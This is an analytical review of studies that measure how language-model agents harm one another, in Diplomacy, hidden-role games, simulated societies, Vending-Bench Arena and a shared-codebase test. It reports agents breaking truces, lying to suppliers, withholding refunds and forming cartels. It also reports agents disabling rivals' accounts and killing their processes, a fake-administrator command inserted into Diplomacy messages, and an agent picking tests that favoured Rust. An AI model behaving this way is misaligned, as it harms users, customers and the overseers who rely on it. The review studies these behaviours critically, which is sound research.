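Lies are easier to study when a game's rules determine which messages are false. *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) introduces a game in which two agents search for food on separate grids. Each agent sees only the other's grid, so each must rely on the other for directions. A message counts as a betrayal if it points to an empty square. Food that the victim fails to find may later appear on the liar's grid, so the liar can benefit.

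Pittaras trained one agent against a partner that was always truthful, and the agent learned to lie and earned more than its partner. A detector trained on the agents' behaviour scored 68 percent on a measure that combines missed betrayals and false alarms, compared with 49 percent for a simple baseline. But when Pittaras used the detector's output to penalise the agents during training, they appeared to learn to fool it. If developers trained agents against a detector, finding few betrayals with that detector is therefore weak evidence that the agents are honest.

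### Language models and their promises

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play standard Diplomacy without special training. To measure broken promises, they tracked four models as each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and sorted them by type, keeping only the clearest if there were several candidates. A second copy checked them against France's next orders. A promise counted as broken if France violated it directly or indirectly, or failed to do what it had promised.

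Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 percent, with the other two models in between. The rates varied widely by type:

| Model | Stay neutral | Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | Join an attack | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
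| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that restricted them most. Incompetence could explain part of this pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but it has to write a valid order to support someone. In the project's main benchmark, the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of models' orders, and support orders were especially likely to be invalid, so some apparent betrayals may have been failed attempts to help. Researchers could check this by separately counting invalid orders that were attempts to keep a promise.

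Broken promises of neutrality are better evidence of deliberate harm, because a player usually has to act against its partner to break one. Kimi K2 broke promises of neutrality three times as often as Gemini. Kimi also made more promises to join attacks, but that explains little of the overall difference in how often the two broke promises. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48 percent of them.

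The judges are another source of uncertainty. In a check on 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o agreed 84 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Copies of one model can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that a human expert would reach the same verdicts. The rates are also not comparable with Cicero's, because Duffy and colleagues divided broken promises by all promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues divided them by all messages.

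Neither study measures the uptake rate. A broken promise may harm nobody, and a player can attack a neighbour it made no promise to. The same will be true of broken truces in business simulations.

One result may show a model choosing not to harm its allies. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when players could not talk. When they could, its lead was 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies. The result fits that explanation, but they did not report testing whether the two leads differed significantly from each other.

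*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label tactics such as reassurance. Researchers could use these labels to find players that reassure their victims just before attacking, even without promising them anything. The game set in ancient China uses Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than those Duffy and colleagues tracked. But each agent has a persona based on historical and philosophical texts, so a betrayal might come from the assigned character.

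### Games that assign the harm

The rules of hidden-role games require some players to harm others in secret. In Werewolf, disguised werewolves kill villagers one at a time, and the survivors discuss whom to execute. Among Us is similar, with impostors hiding among a crew. Melting Pot's Hidden Agenda is a grid-world game of the same kind.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had language-model agents play Among Us. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once the crew no longer outnumbers them. Impostors that refuse to kill can win only if the crew wrongly ejects enough of its own members. Killing is therefore nearly required of impostors, and it works well only when no one sees it.

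*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reduces Secret Hitler, a game in which a small group of fascists hides among liberals, to one decision. Each model read a prepared transcript in which it was already the fascist leader and the other players were demanding to know its side. It could tell the truth and probably lose, or lie and possibly win. The game had a law against lying, but the law had no force because the incoming president could pardon anyone who broke it.

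A lie in this setting is weak evidence about a model's disposition because nearly any model that follows instructions has a reason to lie. Suppose one model in ten has a real tendency to harm others. If 98 percent of those models lie in the game and 90 percent of ordinary models do too, seeing a model lie raises the chance that it is harmful from 10 percent to only 10.8 percent. Seeing it tell the truth is more informative, since that lowers the chance to about 2 percent. Harm that the role doesn't call for would also be more revealing, such as a crew member voting to eject someone it knows is innocent.

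These games still measure whether a model could get away with secret harm if it had a reason to try. *AI Deception* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 killed other players and convinced the survivors that it was innocent. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, earlier studies found that models built for reasoning often excel at deceiving but are worse at detecting it. If that is also true outside games, groups of similar agents may find it hard to punish harm even when they can see the evidence.

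Diplomacy can test the same abilities. Duffy and colleagues instructed models playing Turkey to win over hostile players, which all ran on Mistral Small, a small model. Lying worked in 11 percent of attempts, and inserting a fake administrator's command worked in 31 percent. The researchers had told the models to use these methods, so the results measure how well the methods worked and how easily Mistral Small was fooled. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the model might be either unable or unwilling to deceive.

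## Simulated societies of language-model agents

In a simulated society, researchers describe a small world to several language models in text, let each model control an agent, and record how the agents treat each other. The agents can usually choose whether to do harm, whereas hidden-role games require some players to do it.

Most of these simulations repeat the same loop. At each step, a program sends every agent a description of its health, the food and agents nearby, recent messages, and notes it saved earlier. The agent replies with its reasoning, a new note, perhaps a message to others, and a choice from a list of permitted actions. The program checks that the choice is legal, works out its effects and begins the next step. An agent can therefore harm others only through its messages and the actions the designer has put on the list.

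The list also largely determines the opportunity rate. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. Agents use up energy at every step, gain 50 units by reaching food, and die when they run out. They can share energy, have offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy. One line of the prompt lets an agent attack anyone in its local view, a five-by-five area, but another calls for the number of an "adjacent" agent. If 60 agents stood in random places, an agent would have a target on about 81 percent of steps under the first rule and 45 percent under the second.

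The harm ratio can also depend on the order of play. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated eight hunter-gatherers in *Why Are We Moral?*. Their world has no distances, so any agent can attack any other in any social round. An attacker loses 1 health point per fight. Between agents of equal strength, an attack succeeds 60 percent of the time and takes 6 points from the victim. The expected harm is therefore 3.6 points for each point the attacker loses, a ratio that would pass the threshold of three used for Melting Pot. But this assumes that fights happen in separate social rounds, as the agents' prompts specify. The paper's main text puts fighting in the same round as gathering plants, which can bring in 9 points. An attacker would then give up as much as 10 points, and the ratio could fall to 0.36.

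### Attacks with and without food

Masumori and Ikegami did not tell their agents to survive or to compete. To test the effect of scarcity, they placed two agents near each other with 20 units of energy each and no food, so both would die within about 20 steps. The rules listed no energy loss for attacking, and an agent could attack and move in the same step, so the attacker gave up nothing and gained whatever energy its victim had left. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

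They also ran larger simulations that included food, with up to 60 agents and 1,000 steps. They describe how three of the models behaved there but give no attack rates.

| Model | Attacked, no food | Attacked, no food, "game" sentence | With food |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | Occasional attacks, much sharing |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | More attacks when sharing fell |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | Not described |
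| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | No attacks |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | Not described |

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and version. With so few trials, a model that never attacked could still have a true attack rate as high as 39 percent. GPT-4o's drop from attacking in five trials to attacking in one would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

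Two agents that each make decisions for 10 to 20 steps have 20 to 40 chances to attack in a trial. If the 83 percent figure for GPT-4o counts trials in which either agent attacked, attacking in 4 to 9 percent of decisions would be enough to produce it. The figure is not the share of opportunities that GPT-4o took.

Scarcity and plenty are hard to compare here because the number of agents and the length of the runs changed along with the food supply. An attack could also yield more when food was plentiful. One agent in a sample prompt held 343 units, almost as much as seven food sources, while a starving agent held at most 20. And once the population reached its limit of 60, killing an agent made room for the killer's offspring. So even the attacks in the well-fed groups are poor evidence of spite.

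The agents' writing also suggests that they attacked for gain. One apologised to its victim and explained that it needed energy to survive. Another noted that its neighbour had already attacked it. At least some attacks were therefore retaliation, and at least one victim apparently survived an action that the prompt describes as killing.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's lower attack rate under the "game" sentence as a sign of a genuine survival instinct. A simpler explanation is that the prompt describes attacking as a way to get energy, and a starving agent with no food in sight had few other ways to get any. The researchers saw similar behaviour with milder wording than "attack and kill", but agents could still attack in those versions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the test without food, which does not fit well with the researchers' conclusion that larger models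 are more aggressive. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### Agents with an assigned character

Zhou and colleagues gave each agent one of four characters: selfish, devoted to family, cooperative with those who cooperate, or kind to everyone. Each run started with two agents of each kind. The main results come from 20 runs with GPT-5-mini, eight in the basic setting and four each with scarce food, fewer social rounds, and hidden character labels. (Cutting the social rounds from two per step to one was meant to make coordination harder, but by the prompts' rules it also halved the chances to fight.)

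The researchers describe killings between agents as rare but give no rate. They detail one case from a run with scarce food. At step 2, a selfish agent attacked the other selfish agent without provocation, reasoning that an agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor. It attacked again from steps 4 to 9. The victim never fought back and spent its turns proposing joint hunts. At step 10, a family-focused agent killed the weakened victim, and at step 15 the other agents killed the attacker.

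The prompt explains a good deal of the aggression that Zhou and colleagues call emergent. They use that term because the prompt doesn't tell selfish agents to attack their own type. But it permits the agent to lie, steal or fight "if necessary" and makes a long life and many offspring its only concerns. Every agent also reads that success means having a large family at the end, and when food is scarce, other families compete for it. The visible labels identify the one agent that is certain not to help. The choice to attack that agent still came from the model, as did the decision to strike so early, when the victim had full starting health and had done nothing.

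The attacker's choice to fight rather than rob is also evidence about its motive. Both actions use 1 health point, but robbing brings in 1.8 points on average, while fighting brings in nothing and does twice the damage. An agent that only wanted health points would have robbed its victim. Fighting fits the attacker's stated reason, which was to remove a competitor, but it would also fit spite. Swapping the two agents' labels, or deleting the permission to fight, would show how much the attack depended on each.

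At step 1, before anyone had attacked, one of the cooperative agents proposed eliminating both selfish agents because of their labels. The attacker's later death may therefore not have been punishment for its attack. The prompts may have encouraged this kind of plan. Each agent had to fill in a memory form with a section on retaliation after unfair hunts, where one suggested goal was to fight the offender to death, and there was a checklist for recording whether the agent had followed through.

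The harm a character prompt causes also depends on group size. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models only a general attitude, such as "selfish" or "altruistic". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, first in words and then as code. The strategies then played 20-round games in groups of up to 256.

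In the public goods game, a player can keep 1 point or contribute it to a fund that doubles it and divides the result equally. In the collective risk game, the choice is the same, but everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes. The table shows what happens in one round when a contributor keeps its point instead.

| Game | Change for that player | Total loss to the others |
|---|---|---|
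| Public goods, 4 players | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Public goods, 64 players | +0.97 | 1.97 |
| Collective risk, 64 players, exactly 32 contributing | −1 | 126 |
| Collective risk, 64 players, any other number contributing | +1 | 0 |

The third row is an extreme case of cheap harm, with a ratio of 126. But a player sees only how many others contributed in the previous round, so it can't know that its contribution is the one that matters, and the harm would usually be an accident. In the public goods game, a player always gains by keeping the point, so greed explains the choice. Keeping the point also counts as harm only if contributing is the norm, since the Melting Pot count above left out refusals to help.

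Nobody can tell who failed to contribute, so players can respond only by withholding their own contributions, which hurts everyone. This retaliation works far better in small groups. In a group of four, one other player withholding for a round is enough to cancel the first player's gain, but in a group of 64, 31 others must do so.

The strategies behaved as prompted. When Willis and colleagues ran them through every possible history of a short four-player game, the selfish strategies withheld contributions to the public good 86 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 32 to 61 percent for those meant to serve the group. The latter withheld partly because many contributed only if others had done so first, and Gemini's strategies set the strictest conditions.

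The researchers also simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of more successful users, with 100 runs for each game and group size. In the public goods game, total reward for groups of four ended 65 percent of the way from the worst possible value to the best. For groups of 64, it ended at 4 percent, and 89 percent of users had chosen a selfish prompt. Each strategy was fixed when the model wrote it, so the population became more harmful because of the users' choices, not because any individual agent became more hostile.

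### One defector, by instruction

In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), four agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution for up to 12 rounds, and the researchers instruct one of them to follow a harmful plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these plans for six kinds of behaviour, including greed, threats and panic buying. A greedy fisher, for example, takes 25 units per round until nothing is left. The forecast in its plan is a total catch of 145 units, compared with the 120 that each agent collected in the best cooperative groups.

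These results show how much damage one agent can cause, and the groups without a defector show how the models behaved on their own. The results can't show how often models choose to harm each other. The figures for groups with a defector are averages across all six behaviours, and the paper doesn't report how many runs they include. Overuse is the share of harvests above the sustainable level.

| Model | Rounds survived, no defector | Rounds survived, one defector | Overuse, no defector | Overuse, one defector |
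|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Cooperative groups stayed perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, though Kulshreshtha and colleagues do not limit the claim to those models in their summary. Mistral 7B's agents used up the resource in one round even without a defector, more likely through incompetence than hostility.

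The agent instructed to defect also can't account for all of the overuse. If all four agents harvest every round, the defector makes only a quarter of the harvests, yet overuse exceeded 25 percent for every model except GPT-5-mini, so the other agents must have overharvested as well. They may have been taking what they could before the stock ran out, or they may have kept to their usual catch after the defector had reduced the stock too far to sustain it. Comparing each agent's catch before and after the first defection would help to distinguish these explanations.

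One of the six behaviours is "punishment", which the researchers trace to Hamilton's theory of spite. In the sample plan, the agent warns that if anyone takes more than 8 units, it will take 40 in every later round. Taking that much hurts the innocent agents as much as the guilty one. The resource still lasted longest under punishment, because the agent cooperates until someone breaks the limit.

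### Actions that agents write themselves

Counting gets harder when agents write code or free text instead of choosing from a list. In *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two teams of two agents compete in the video game Minecraft for two minutes at a time by writing short programs. In one of the two games, each team harvests mushrooms from its own area. A team can sabotage its rival by breaking the rival's mushrooms or by placing slime blocks in its area, which stop mushrooms from growing back while there are more than seven. In the other game, teams cook food and can destroy crops that the rival needs.

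The rules neither forbid nor require sabotage, but the scoring rewards it. A team's result is its own points minus the other team's, so denying the rival a point is worth as much as earning one. But sabotage takes time, and among the programmed opponents in the mushroom game, the one that never sabotaged scored the most points.

Schipper and colleagues ran their own agent system on each of three models. Under their design, each model played five episodes against each of five opponents in both games, repeated three times, for a total of 150 episodes. They measured sabotage as how many fewer points the rival scored than it did against a team that did nothing.

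| Team | Own points | Points denied to rival | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.05 | 1.55 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.10 | 1.00 | 40% |
| o3-mini | 7.91 | 2.44 | 36% |
| Random actions | 1.33 | 0.67 | 15% |

The researchers conclude that o3-mini concentrated on sabotage and scored lower as a result. If so, it gave up more points than it took from its rivals, because it earned about 5 points less than GPT-4o and denied its rivals less than 1 point more than GPT-4o did. Greed would not explain that choice well. But o3-mini may instead have farmed badly. Its slow replies left it idle for an average of about nine seconds per episode, which accounts for only a small part of the 5-point difference.

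Points denied also don't measure how often agents commit sabotage. A team moving at random denied its rivals 0.67 points, more than a quarter of o3-mini's figure, presumably without any plan. In a match between two copies of the GPT-4o system, one team harvested potatoes and failed to replant them, which ruined the crop for everyone. In a later episode of the same series, an agent destroyed the potato plants on purpose, but its rival had already picked all the potatoes it needed, so the earlier accident may well have done more damage. To measure how often agents choose sabotage, researchers would have to check the agents' programs for each attempt to destroy something and record whether the rival still needed it.

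Experience seems to make sabotage more effective. After five episodes against the same opponent, the GPT-4o system denied that opponent 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 points for an opponent it had not met.

An agent with full control of a computer isn't limited to a fixed list of actions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

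Each agent had its own machine, so it could reach the others mainly through messages. The problems the researchers list include "agent-to-agent libelous sharing" and the spread of unsafe practices between agents. A damaging message could have lasting effects because the agents could rewrite their own instructions.

The study gives no rate for such harm because Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that failures can happen. People initiated most of the agents' actions, often to cause trouble, and the agents rarely acted on their own even when they had the means. An incident in this setting is therefore evidence that one agent can be used against another, but only weak evidence that agents choose to harm each other. A later study could estimate a rate by dividing the number of incidents by the number of scheduled check-ins, which by default happen every 30 minutes, or about 670 times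 per agent in two weeks. Most of those check-ins, however, would involve no chance to harm anyone. Business simulations and coding agents raise the same problem.

### Which studies varied visibility or punishment

The rules of these simulations usually fixed whether other agents could see a harmful act and respond to it. The clearest exception is *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), in which agents share a renewable resource and can pay to fine one another. The designer therefore sets both the cost to the punisher and the harm to the target. In simulations with ten rule-based agents, the researchers turned punishment off partway through, and cooperation faded. They also varied the severity of punishment.

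In those simulations, each agent can inspect only one randomly chosen agent per round, so an offender would escape notice in about 35 percent of rounds even if all ten agents always inspected someone. The language-model version drops the numerical test for guilt. Instead, an agent reads a summary of what a few others did and decides whom to fine, so it could fine an innocent agent.

| Study | Who could identify the culprit | Possible reply | What the researchers varied |
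|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | The victim, if it survived | Attack back | Neither |
| Zhou and colleagues | Everyone | Fight, rob, or refuse to hunt together | Visibility of character labels, but not of acts |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | The other agents, according to the sample punishment plan | Object, or take more | Punishment, as one of the defector's six scripted behaviours |
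| Willis and colleagues | Nobody | Stop cooperating | Neither, though larger groups weaken the reply |
| Schipper and colleagues | The rival team, which sees messages announcing most actions | Sabotage in return | Neither |
| Gupta and colleagues | Agents that happen to inspect the culprit | Pay to fine it | Whether punishment exists and how severe it is |

In the hunter-gatherer world, selfish families lasted about 30 steps longer when the labels showing their type were hidden, but others could still see them rob and refuse to share, and eventually shut them out. Selfish agents survived to the end in none of the four runs with hidden labels and two of the eight basic runs, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues did not test what selfish agents would do if nobody could see who had attacked. Willis and colleagues used games in which nobody could see who had defected,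 so there is no version with visible defectors for comparison.

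## Simulated markets and shared computers

An agent that runs a business or works on a shared computer can write any email, set any price, or run any command that its account permits, rather than choosing from a short list of moves. To find the opportunities for harm, researchers therefore have to study what the agents tried, whereas in Melting Pot they can just read the rules.

### How Vending-Bench Arena works

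*Vending-Bench 2* comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave when they work for long periods without supervision. In it, a language model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location, finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end of the year.

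Vending-Bench Arena puts several vending machines at the same location, with a different agent running each one. The agents compete for customers, but they can also email, trade with and pay each other. In the July 2026 round, they used human names. Each agent knew that its rivals were AI models but not which model was behind which name.

The agents could also complain to their management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint brought the same automatic reply, which acknowledged the complaint but promised no action, and that management never intervened. The retaliation loss p therefore came only from rivals, which could cut their prices or stop trading with the culprit. But the agents had no way to tell this at the start, so any early restraint may have been an attempt to avoid punishment by management.

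Accounts of the scoring differ, which affects how to interpret the agents' motives. According to Andon Labs, all scoring is individual, and the instructions for the solo version tell the model that only its bank balance counts. TechRepublic describes the mission as making more money than the other models. If only the balance counts, a rival's loss helps an agent only when it brings the agent money, for example by sending it the rival's customers. If an agent believes it must make more money than the others, any loss to a close rival helps it, so it might have a reason other than spite to do harm that earns it nothing.

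### Eleven broken truces

The July round matched Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents repeatedly agreed to stop undercutting each other's prices, then broke the agreements. Over all the games, Opus 5 broke 11, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the round, describes one betrayal. All three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

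Suppose that customers buy 30 bottles a day in total, always choose the cheapest machine, and split evenly when prices are equal. (These sales figures are invented, but the first three prices come from the game.)

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| Everyone charges $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |
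| Everyone charges $1.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

If keeping the truce is the reference action, Sol's price cut does $13.00 of harm per day (H). Sol gains $12.70, so its own cost c is −$12.70. The remaining 30 cents goes to the customers, who pay a cent less per bottle.

How much Sol loses to retaliation depends on how far its rivals cut their prices. If they only match Sol's $2.14, Sol loses its extra customers but earns just 10 cents a day less than under the truce. At that rate, the losses would take 127 days to cancel out a single day's gain. If the rivals start a price war that ends at $1.60, Sol earns $5.50 a day less than under the truce, which cancels out the gain within three days. A price war hurts the rivals equally, though, so they may prefer to avoid one.

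Opus 5 responded by matching the price. It accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report Sol to management, reasoning that Sol had competed and not committed fraud. Sol then complained to management about Opus 5's price cut and asked them to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

Opus 5's point about competition is reasonable. The Melting Pot count left out eating food before another player reaches it, and cutting a price to win customers is similar. This case differs because of the promise. Rivals that trust a truce keep their prices high, so they lose more when someone breaks it than if they had been on guard.

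In another game, Opus 5 and Kimi had a deal that Sol refused to join. When Sol undercut them both, Opus 5 broke the deal by immediately lowering its own prices, then waited a week to tell Kimi. Opus 5 had to respond to Sol somehow, so self-protection could explain the price cut, but it doesn't explain the silence, which gave Kimi less reason to cut its prices too.

The count of 11 broken truces leaves out how many truces each agent joined and how many chances it had to break them, so it is not an uptake rate. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) states that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. If, to use invented totals, Opus 5 joined 40 truces and Sol joined four, then Opus 5 broke 28 percent of its truces and Sol broke 50 percent. The model with the most betrayals is therefore not necessarily the one most likely to betray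 a given partner.

Some of Opus 5's betrayals were clearly deliberate. It once refused to agree on minimum prices on the grounds that this would violate the Sherman Act, a US law against restricting competition. Later it emailed Sol to call for an end to the price war and offer to accept a fixed price. According to Сизов, its private reasoning shows that it planned to offer cooperation while cutting the prices of its most profitable products.

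Opus 5 also started selling goods wholesale to its rivals without being asked. It offered them large discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and it also made threats. An agent that supplies its competitors can do more harm than one that only undercuts them, because it can also cut off their stock. Doing so would lose it the wholesale profit, so the harm ratio would depend on how easily the rival could find another supplier.

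All of this conduct could have increased Opus 5's balance, so gain is enough to explain it. Selling below cost with no prospect of charging those customers more later would be better evidence of spite, but the reported betrayals include nothing like that.

Developers' own assessments can look quite different. Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. That claim is compatible with the broken truces, because an overall rate averages over many kinds of situations, and a model could be honest in most of them but still mislead competitors when it is trying to make money. A separate rate for situations with rivals would be much more useful for judging how a model treats other agents.

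### What refusing refunds was worth

Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over its six Arena games, while Sol refunded $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and had no clear penalty.

The savings were probably small. According to TechFeed, Sol finished the July round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. If Sol's $655 also covers six games, Opus 5 could have matched Sol's refunds for about $108 a game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance.

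Some reports of the Arena round, including TechRepublic's, give Opus 5 a much larger balance of $11,182. That figure is its average in the separate solo test, where it had no competitors, so it doesn't measure what Opus 5 earned while breaking truces. Sol won the Arena round, despite paying far more in refunds.

The $108 gain is small, but it is roughly a quarter of the $400 or so by which Sol finished ahead of Opus 5. An agent that cares about finishing first therefore has a stronger reason to refuse them than one that only wants a healthy balance.

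The victims here were simulated customers, not competing agents, so these refusals don't count toward the rate of harm between agents. They do show that harm can be impossible to punish even when it is clear who did it. A customer knows which machine kept the money, but Opus 5 saw no penalty for ignoring the complaint and apparently treated that as reason enough to ignore it.

### Cartels before and after July

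A price cartel is an unusual case in a study of harm between agents, because its members benefit while customers pay higher prices. It harms other agents when a member cheats or when the cartel works against a competitor outside it. Reports about Vending-Bench often list collusion and betrayal together, but a model that always kept its cartel agreements would not harm the other members by colluding.

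Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in an Arena game, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also told customers that refunds were on the way but never paid them. Opus 5 was slightly more honest with customers, mostly ignoring them instead of lying to them.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games that Claude Fable 5 played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did.

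| Arena round | Models | Collusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 sometimes joined | Fable 5 finished last |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three took part | Sol finished first, with about $7,400 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | None | GPT-6 Sol finished first, with $10,530 |

In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time.

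The emails provide a better comparison than a simple count of cartels, because they partly separate how many chances a model had to propose a deal from how often it did so. Fable 5 sent its rivals about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances. Even after allowing for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordinating prices was more than double Opus 4.8's.

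Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In its written reasoning, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation". Later in the same game, it considered a price agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization".

Fable 5 lied to a supplier and colluded with rivals, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that its limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much damage the act would do. If so, ease of detection would directly affect how often agents choose harmful acts, even when punishment is unlikely. The evidence is thin, since fraud differs from price-fixing in many ways besides how easy it is to detect. A proper test would vary only the chance of detection for one kind of act.

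In the September round, by contrast, Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and rejected it every time. Calculating an uptake rate requires records like this one, which include the opportunities that the agent declined. If the 30 occasions were independent, Opus 5.5's true rate of accepting could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The count also covers only the occasions when the model considered colluding, and it may have had other chances that it didn't notice.

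Andon Labs reports that all three September models lied to suppliers, that Grok 4.7 also lied to rivals, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. The testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes about prices, which models often make. The same approach would improve counts of broken promises in Diplomacy, where failed orders can look like betrayals.

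The final balances don't show that collusion helped the group. The three agents in the July round ended with about $17,600 between them, compared with about $26,600 in September, when nobody colluded. The September round used newer models, which may just have been better at business. But broken truces may also have led to price wars that left all the July agents poorer.

Agents can collude without private messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another experiment, in which three to eight agents sold the same product, bought at the same wholesale price. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents that couldn't talk directly still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Visible prices let agents detect a rival that undercuts them, but they also make a cartel easier to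 maintain.

### Three agents, one codebase

In an experiment from the same work by Anthropic, three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a server that all three could reach, and it could end up in only one language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model. They got the idea for the test from similar behaviour they had seen in real use.

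Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other while protecting their own changes. They disabled other agents' accounts and ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' processes. Some agents also disguised their programs or made them look like someone else's.

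The researchers sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | What it means | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One side locked the others out, for example by removing their access | Together with unsettled conflicts, most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | Some episodes |
| Truce | All three agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down | 98 percent of Mythos 5 episodes |
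| Not settled | The conflict was still going when the time ran out | Dozens of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes |

Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours. Agents that reached a truce often removed their harmful code, left notes explaining that they had conflicting instructions, and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that the others had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

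Mythos 5's result is impressive, but the 98 percent of conflicts that ended in agreement can include conflicts with sabotage. In some episodes, an agent running Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. The table of endings would record such an episode as a truce. Anthropic points out that Mythos-class models often succeed in locking out the others before they resolve the conflict. A more capable model may therefore do harm faster and repair it more reliably. To measure uptake, researchers would need to record the first harmful act in each episode, how long its effects lasted, and how the episode ended.

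Some users also lost out from the truces. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which of three languages made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents accepted the result and gave up on the rewrites their users had asked for. No agent attacked another at that stage, but none of the users had agreed to settle the question this way.

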